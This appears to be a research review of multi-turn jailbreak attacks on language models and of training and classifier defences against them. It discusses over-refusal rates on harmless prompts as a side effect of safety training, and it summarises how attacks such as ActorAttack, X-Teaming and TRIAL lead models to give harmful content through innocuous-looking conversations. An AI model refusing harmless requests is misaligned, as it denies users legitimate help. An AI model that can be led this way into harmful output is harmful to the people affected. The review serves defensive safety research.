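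The advantage of multi-turn attacks may also depend on the technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether attackers can get AI agents to make unauthorized payments. In attacks that used forged receipts, unauthorized transfers rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Success rates in five other attack categories hardly changed. This is one narrow setting, but it shows how a single technique can produce a large average advantage for multi-turn attacks.

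Multi-turn attacks probably exploit a real weakness, but a much smaller one than most headline comparisons imply. The best evidence for ActorAttack is still from o1-preview, where its success rate was 60 per cent and CodeAttack's was 2 per cent. A few extra attempts are unlikely to explain such a large difference, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Current models

ActorAttack works much less well on recent models. Wei and colleagues ran it and X-Teaming for five turns on each of 159 HarmBench requests, with these results:

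| Model | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.1% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.7% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.4% | 46.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 13.2% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.2% | 13.8% |

These rates are not directly comparable with the 77.7 per cent that Ren and colleagues reported, because their method had three conversations per request. MT-JailBench's limited-budget tests are a closer match. In those tests, ActorAttack succeeded on 31 per cent of requests to GPT-4o and 15 per cent to GPT-5, so 8 per cent on GPT-5.6 Luna would continue a steady decline among OpenAI's models. Other models have improved less. A low rate for ActorAttack also does not mean a model is safe in conversation generally, since X-Teaming succeeded on 46.5 per cent of requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

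Developers' own tests of their strongest models are less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but responded badly to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. This is slight evidence that multi-turn and single-message safety are partly separate, since the two would be expected to worsen together if multi-turn safety were just single-message safety repeated. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, although Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers in a new multi-turn test about elections.

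OpenAI reports a clearer improvement. It describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", meaning longer runs of messages or actions. In jailbreak tests about cyber misuse, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. These tests cover only one area of harm, and they are only indirect evidence of robustness to ordinary-looking conversations like ActorAttack's.

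## SafeMTData and the attempt to widen safety training

SafeMTData is a set of training conversations that Ren and colleagues made with ActorAttack. It applies the fourth premise of their argument, that safety training must cover more kinds of input. If the premise is right, a model trained on these conversations should resist both ActorAttack and attacks that the data does not contain.

### How Ren and colleagues built the data

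Ren and colleagues began with 600 harmful instructions from an existing safety dataset, excluding any that overlapped with HarmBench so that a model could not do well on that test just by having seen its requests. They then used one language model, WizardLM-2-8x22B, to attack another, DeepSeek's chat model, and kept the conversations in which the attack succeeded. A judge model found the first harmful answer in each conversation, and they replaced it with a refusal.

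The position of the refusal matters because ActorAttack often obtains harmful material before the last question. If the refusal came only at the end, the earlier harmful answers would stay in the training data and the model would learn to give them. If it came at the first question, the model would learn to refuse harmless questions about history or science.

The judge therefore determines where an ordinary conversation becomes a harmful one. Ren and colleagues compared their GPT-4o judge with the majority vote of ten human raters, and the attack success rates it gave for ActorAttack were within 6 percentage points of the raters' on three models. But they checked only whether the judge could tell that an attack had succeeded, not whether it could identify the first harmful answer. If it flagged answers too early, the model would learn to refuse harmless requests.

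Ren and colleagues mixed one part safety data with two parts UltraChat, a collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. A model fine-tuned only on conversations that end in refusal could start refusing almost everything or get worse at unrelated tasks. UltraChat gives the model helpful answers to imitate as well.

The 2024 version of the paper gives the size of the full training set as 1,000 examples, and the 2025 version gives it as 1,680. The scores that appear in both versions are identical, so the two figures almost certainly refer to the same model's training data. The *SafeMTData* page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, lists about 2,280 rows. That equals 1,680 plus 600, which favours the larger figure and suggests that the release includes 600 rows besides the training conversations.

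### Results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two amounts of the data. The first two rows below show attack success rates, where lower is better, and the others show capability scores.

| Test | Before | 500 examples | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 78% | 34% | 32% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 14% | 12% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.94 | 75.51 | 73.31 |
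| HumanEval (programming) | 58.54 | 55.49 | 52.44 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.61 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.51 | 66.75 | 66.94 |

The training clearly reduced ActorAttack's success rate, but the attack still succeeded on about a third of requests. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first 500 examples. The rest lowered the success rate by only 2 more points, while the mathematics and programming scores kept falling about as fast as before. More conversations of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

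The losses in ability are moderate. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 6-point drop amounts to ten problems and could partly be chance. The model also got about 60 more of GSM8K's 1,319 problems wrong, which is harder to attribute to chance. Some of the loss may have come from the UltraChat data or from fine-tuning in general. Ren and colleagues report no results for a model trained on the UltraChat data alone, which they would have needed to separate these causes.

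The Crescendo result matters most for the fourth premise because Crescendo was not in the training data. The attack's success rate halved, which looks like real safety generalization. However, the starting rate was 24 per cent, the figure in the 2024 version. The 2025 version gives 60 per cent but leaves Crescendo out of its table of fine-tuning results, so it's unclear how well the trained model would resist the more successful version of the attack.

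The experiment also covered only one small model, and ActorAttack generated both the training conversations and the main test. Training and testing used different attacking models and separate sets of harmful requests, but a model could still have learned to recognize ActorAttack's style of questioning.

### Coverage or training method?

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, are a training method that can use any harmful data. The method works on the model's internal activity rather than the words of its refusals. It pushes that activity away from its usual pattern when the model processes harmful text, so that the model cannot easily continue, and keeps it close to what it was on harmless text.

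Ren and colleagues also tested this method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Circuit breakers trained on single messages lowered ActorAttack's success rate to 28 per cent, slightly below the 32 per cent from supervised fine-tuning on SafeMTData. Circuit breakers trained on the multi-turn data lowered it to 16.5 per cent.

A better training method therefore did at least as well as wider coverage, without any multi-turn examples, which counts against the claim that safety training must cover more kinds of input. Coverage still helped, since the multi-turn data removed about two-fifths of the successful attacks that remained under circuit breakers. There is no comparison with supervised fine-tuning on single messages, which would show how much of the fall from 78 to 32 per cent came from using conversations and how much from doing more safety training.

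### A test against a different attack

X-Teaming, a 2025 paper that presents a multi-turn attack of the same name, also introduced XGuard-Train, a dataset of 30,000 attack conversations, again with refusals in place of harmful answers. The paper compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned on ordinary instructions alone, on a mix that included SafeMTData, and on a mix that included 14,000 XGuard-Train conversations. The table gives attack success rates.

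| Safety data | Llama, ActorAttack | Llama, X-Teaming | Qwen, ActorAttack | Qwen, X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44% | 80.5% | 21.4% | 79.2% |
| SafeMTData | 8.9% | 49.1% | 8.8% | 77.4% |
| XGuard-Train | 18.9% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 40.9% |

Each dataset worked best against the attack that had produced it, so the fairest comparison is how each did against the other attack. On Llama, training on SafeMTData cut X-Teaming's successes by about 40 per cent, and training on XGuard-Train cut ActorAttack's by nearly 60 per cent. On Qwen, neither dataset helped much against the other's attack. XGuard-Train also had many more conversations, so its advantage on Llama may come from size as well as variety.

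Even the 49.1 per cent figure comes from a test with a limited attacker. With more plans, longer conversations and more rewriting, X-Teaming succeeded on 93.7 per cent of requests to the Llama model trained with SafeMTData and 52.2 per cent of requests to the one trained with XGuard-Train. SafeMTData did not help against single-message attacks either. On one set of adversarial prompts, the Llama model gave harmful answers 27.3 per cent of the time with SafeMTData and 25.8 per cent without it.

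These results count against the fourth premise if it means adding data from one attack at a time. Such training helps a lot against that attack but rather little against the next one. A broader mix of attacks might do better, but the Qwen results suggest that even 14,000 varied conversations may not be enough.

The side effects of training on SafeMTData also varied by model. Llama's GSM8K score barely changed, but Qwen's fell from 70 to 33 per cent. Qwen probably kept its mathematical ability, since its score on a harder mathematics test rose slightly. The fall on GSM8K may have more to do with how it wrote its answers.

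### Refusing harmless conversations

Ren and colleagues did not test whether their trained model wrongly refuses harmless conversations. I think this is the biggest gap in the experiment. Most of the messages in a SafeMTData conversation look ordinary, so a model might learn to treat a series of detailed questions about a historical figure as a reason to refuse. ActorAttack would then succeed less often, but the model would also be less useful to students.

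Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe how safety training can make a model reject innocent requests. Harmful training requests also contain harmless parts, such as a mention of making a video or the words "Can you help me". The model can learn to associate those parts with refusal, along with the harmful aim, and then refuse innocent requests that contain them. SafeMTData may partly avoid this problem because each conversation also includes helpful answers before the refusal, but only a test could confirm that.

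Researchers have tests for excessive refusal, but the results depend on the test. XSTest, a common one, has 250 harmless prompts that look risky. *FalseReject* (2025) has about 16,000 examples across 44 sensitive topics. In its comparison, models rejected about 40 per cent of the FalseReject prompts and 12 per cent of the XSTest prompts, so a model that does well on the older test may still refuse far too many harmless requests.

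The wording of the refusals may also be part of the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* splits a refusal into a statement that the model will not help and the reasons why. Training on the reasons alone reduced wrongful refusals and kept the model safe. The same change would be easy to try on SafeMTData because a language model wrote its refusals.

### Refusing in the middle of an answer

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, looked at where in an answer refusals occur. In ordinary safety data, the refusal comes first. Two versions of Llama 3 had learned this pattern, and 99.5 per cent of their refusals began within the first five tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. Such a model refuses or complies based on the request alone, and it tends to finish a harmful answer once it has started one. This fits CodeAttack well, because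 the harmful content appears only partway through the program.

Their method trains the model on a harmful request $q$, a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $\hat{r}$, and minimizes the following loss:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(r \mid q, \hat{r}_{<k})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log P(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat{r}_{<t})\right]$$

The first term trains the model to continue with a refusal after the opening of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point $k$. The second trains it to switch to "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer. The model gets no reward for writing the harmful text itself.

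The researchers judged the answers themselves and found that CodeAttack's success rate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.5 to 5.5 per cent. The model's ability scores dropped slightly, from 91.6 to 89.0 on GSM8K and from 78.4 to 77.6 on MMLU.

Yuan and colleagues then tested the parts of the method on the base version of Llama-3-70B, where CodeAttack succeeded 86 per cent of the time after ordinary safety training. The rate was 88 per cent with only the first term, 28 per cent with only the second, and 21.5 per cent with both. A standard method that trains a model to prefer safe answers to harmful ones left the rate at 87.5 per cent, despite using the same safety data.

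Yuan and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence that the training method can matter more than what the training data covers. Their 3,000 harmful instructions came from BeaverTails, a general safety dataset, not CodeAttack, yet refusal carried over to CodeAttack's programs. This is a fairly good example of what Ren and colleagues had called for in the CodeAttack paper. Yuan and colleagues did not test the method on ActorAttack, where each answer may contain only a little harmful content.

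It also made wrongful refusals much more common. A later version of the paper reports an over-refusal rate of 64 per cent on XSTest, compared with 18.8 per cent after ordinary safety training. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought the rate down to 18 per cent, while the average success rate of six attacks rose only from 8.8 to 13.2 per cent. The remaining XSTest prompts served as the test, so this fix might work less well on other harmless questions.

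### Training on how a conversation ends

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model and a target model in turn over three rounds, so the target faced new attack conversations each time. They also replaced fixed refusals with reinforcement learning that scored each answer by how safe and helpful the conversation was at its end. This discourages answers that look harmless but lead to harmful ones later, and it partly avoids having to choose one point in the conversation for the refusal.

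ActorAttack's success rate on a small model, Zephyr-7B, fell from 43.5 to 12.5 per cent, and that of RedQueen, another multi-turn attack, from 57.5 to 19.5 per cent. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench hardly changed. Guo and colleagues count both attacks as outside the training data, but this is only partly true, because they had taught the attacking model to split a harmful request into less harmful questions, a tactic they took from existing multi-turn attacks.

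Generating conversations and training on them used about 20 per cent more tokens in total than training on the last answer alone. The effect on wrongful refusals is less clear. Guo and colleagues report a 5.62 per cent increase, but their overall XSTest score, where lower is better, fell from 0.283 to 0.231. They say their hand-written attack templates limit the variety of the conversations.

### Explaining and enabling

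Ren returned to defence as a co-author of Chua and colleagues' study of ethical dilemmas. Their attack, TRIAL, uses several messages to present a harmful act as the lesser of two evils, so that the model's own moral reasoning leads it to help. Refusing every dilemma would protect a model from TRIAL but make it useless for discussing ethics.

Chua and colleagues' defence, ERR, therefore separates answers that explain an ethical question from answers that enable harm. It uses LoRA, a way of training a small set of added weights, with a gate tied to harm. They report that ERR strongly resists reasoning-based attacks and preserves the model's usefulness.

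The distinction would also suit ActorAttack. A historical account of why people supported a harmful policy is an explanation, while a leaflet arguing for the policy is propaganda, even if the two share most of their facts. SafeMTData uses a cruder distinction, between answering and refusing. Even with the finer distinction, hard cases would remain, because a detailed enough explanation of how someone did something dangerous can also enable another person to do it.

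### Classifiers at Anthropic

A developer can also leave the model as it is and add classifiers, separate systems that check its inputs and outputs. The filters that Ren and colleagues tried on CodeAttack mostly failed, but Anthropic has reported much better results with classifiers trained for the purpose.

According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, participants in a public challenge found one universal jailbreak against the first version of the classifiers. That version raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that both increases made the system less practical to deploy.

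The first version examined outputs in isolation, which is a weakness when an attacker spreads a harmful aim over several messages. The new version judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. A classifier that needs little computing power checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. Some of the checks also read the model's internal activity, which takes little extra computation because the model has already produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system needs a fortieth of the computing power of a baseline classifier that also reads whole exchanges, and refuses 0.05 per cent of production traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it.

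A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is very low, but most production traffic has nothing to do with dangerous subjects, so the rate for a chemistry student or a historian of terrorism could be much higher. The figures also aren't comparable with those for SafeMTData, because the classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, not to lower the success rate on HarmBench. Still, a system that reads the whole exchange can work even when the user's questions look harmless, which makes it a natural defence against ActorAttack. It would have to recognize harmful content that builds up over several answers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that attackers usually find ways around defences that once worked.
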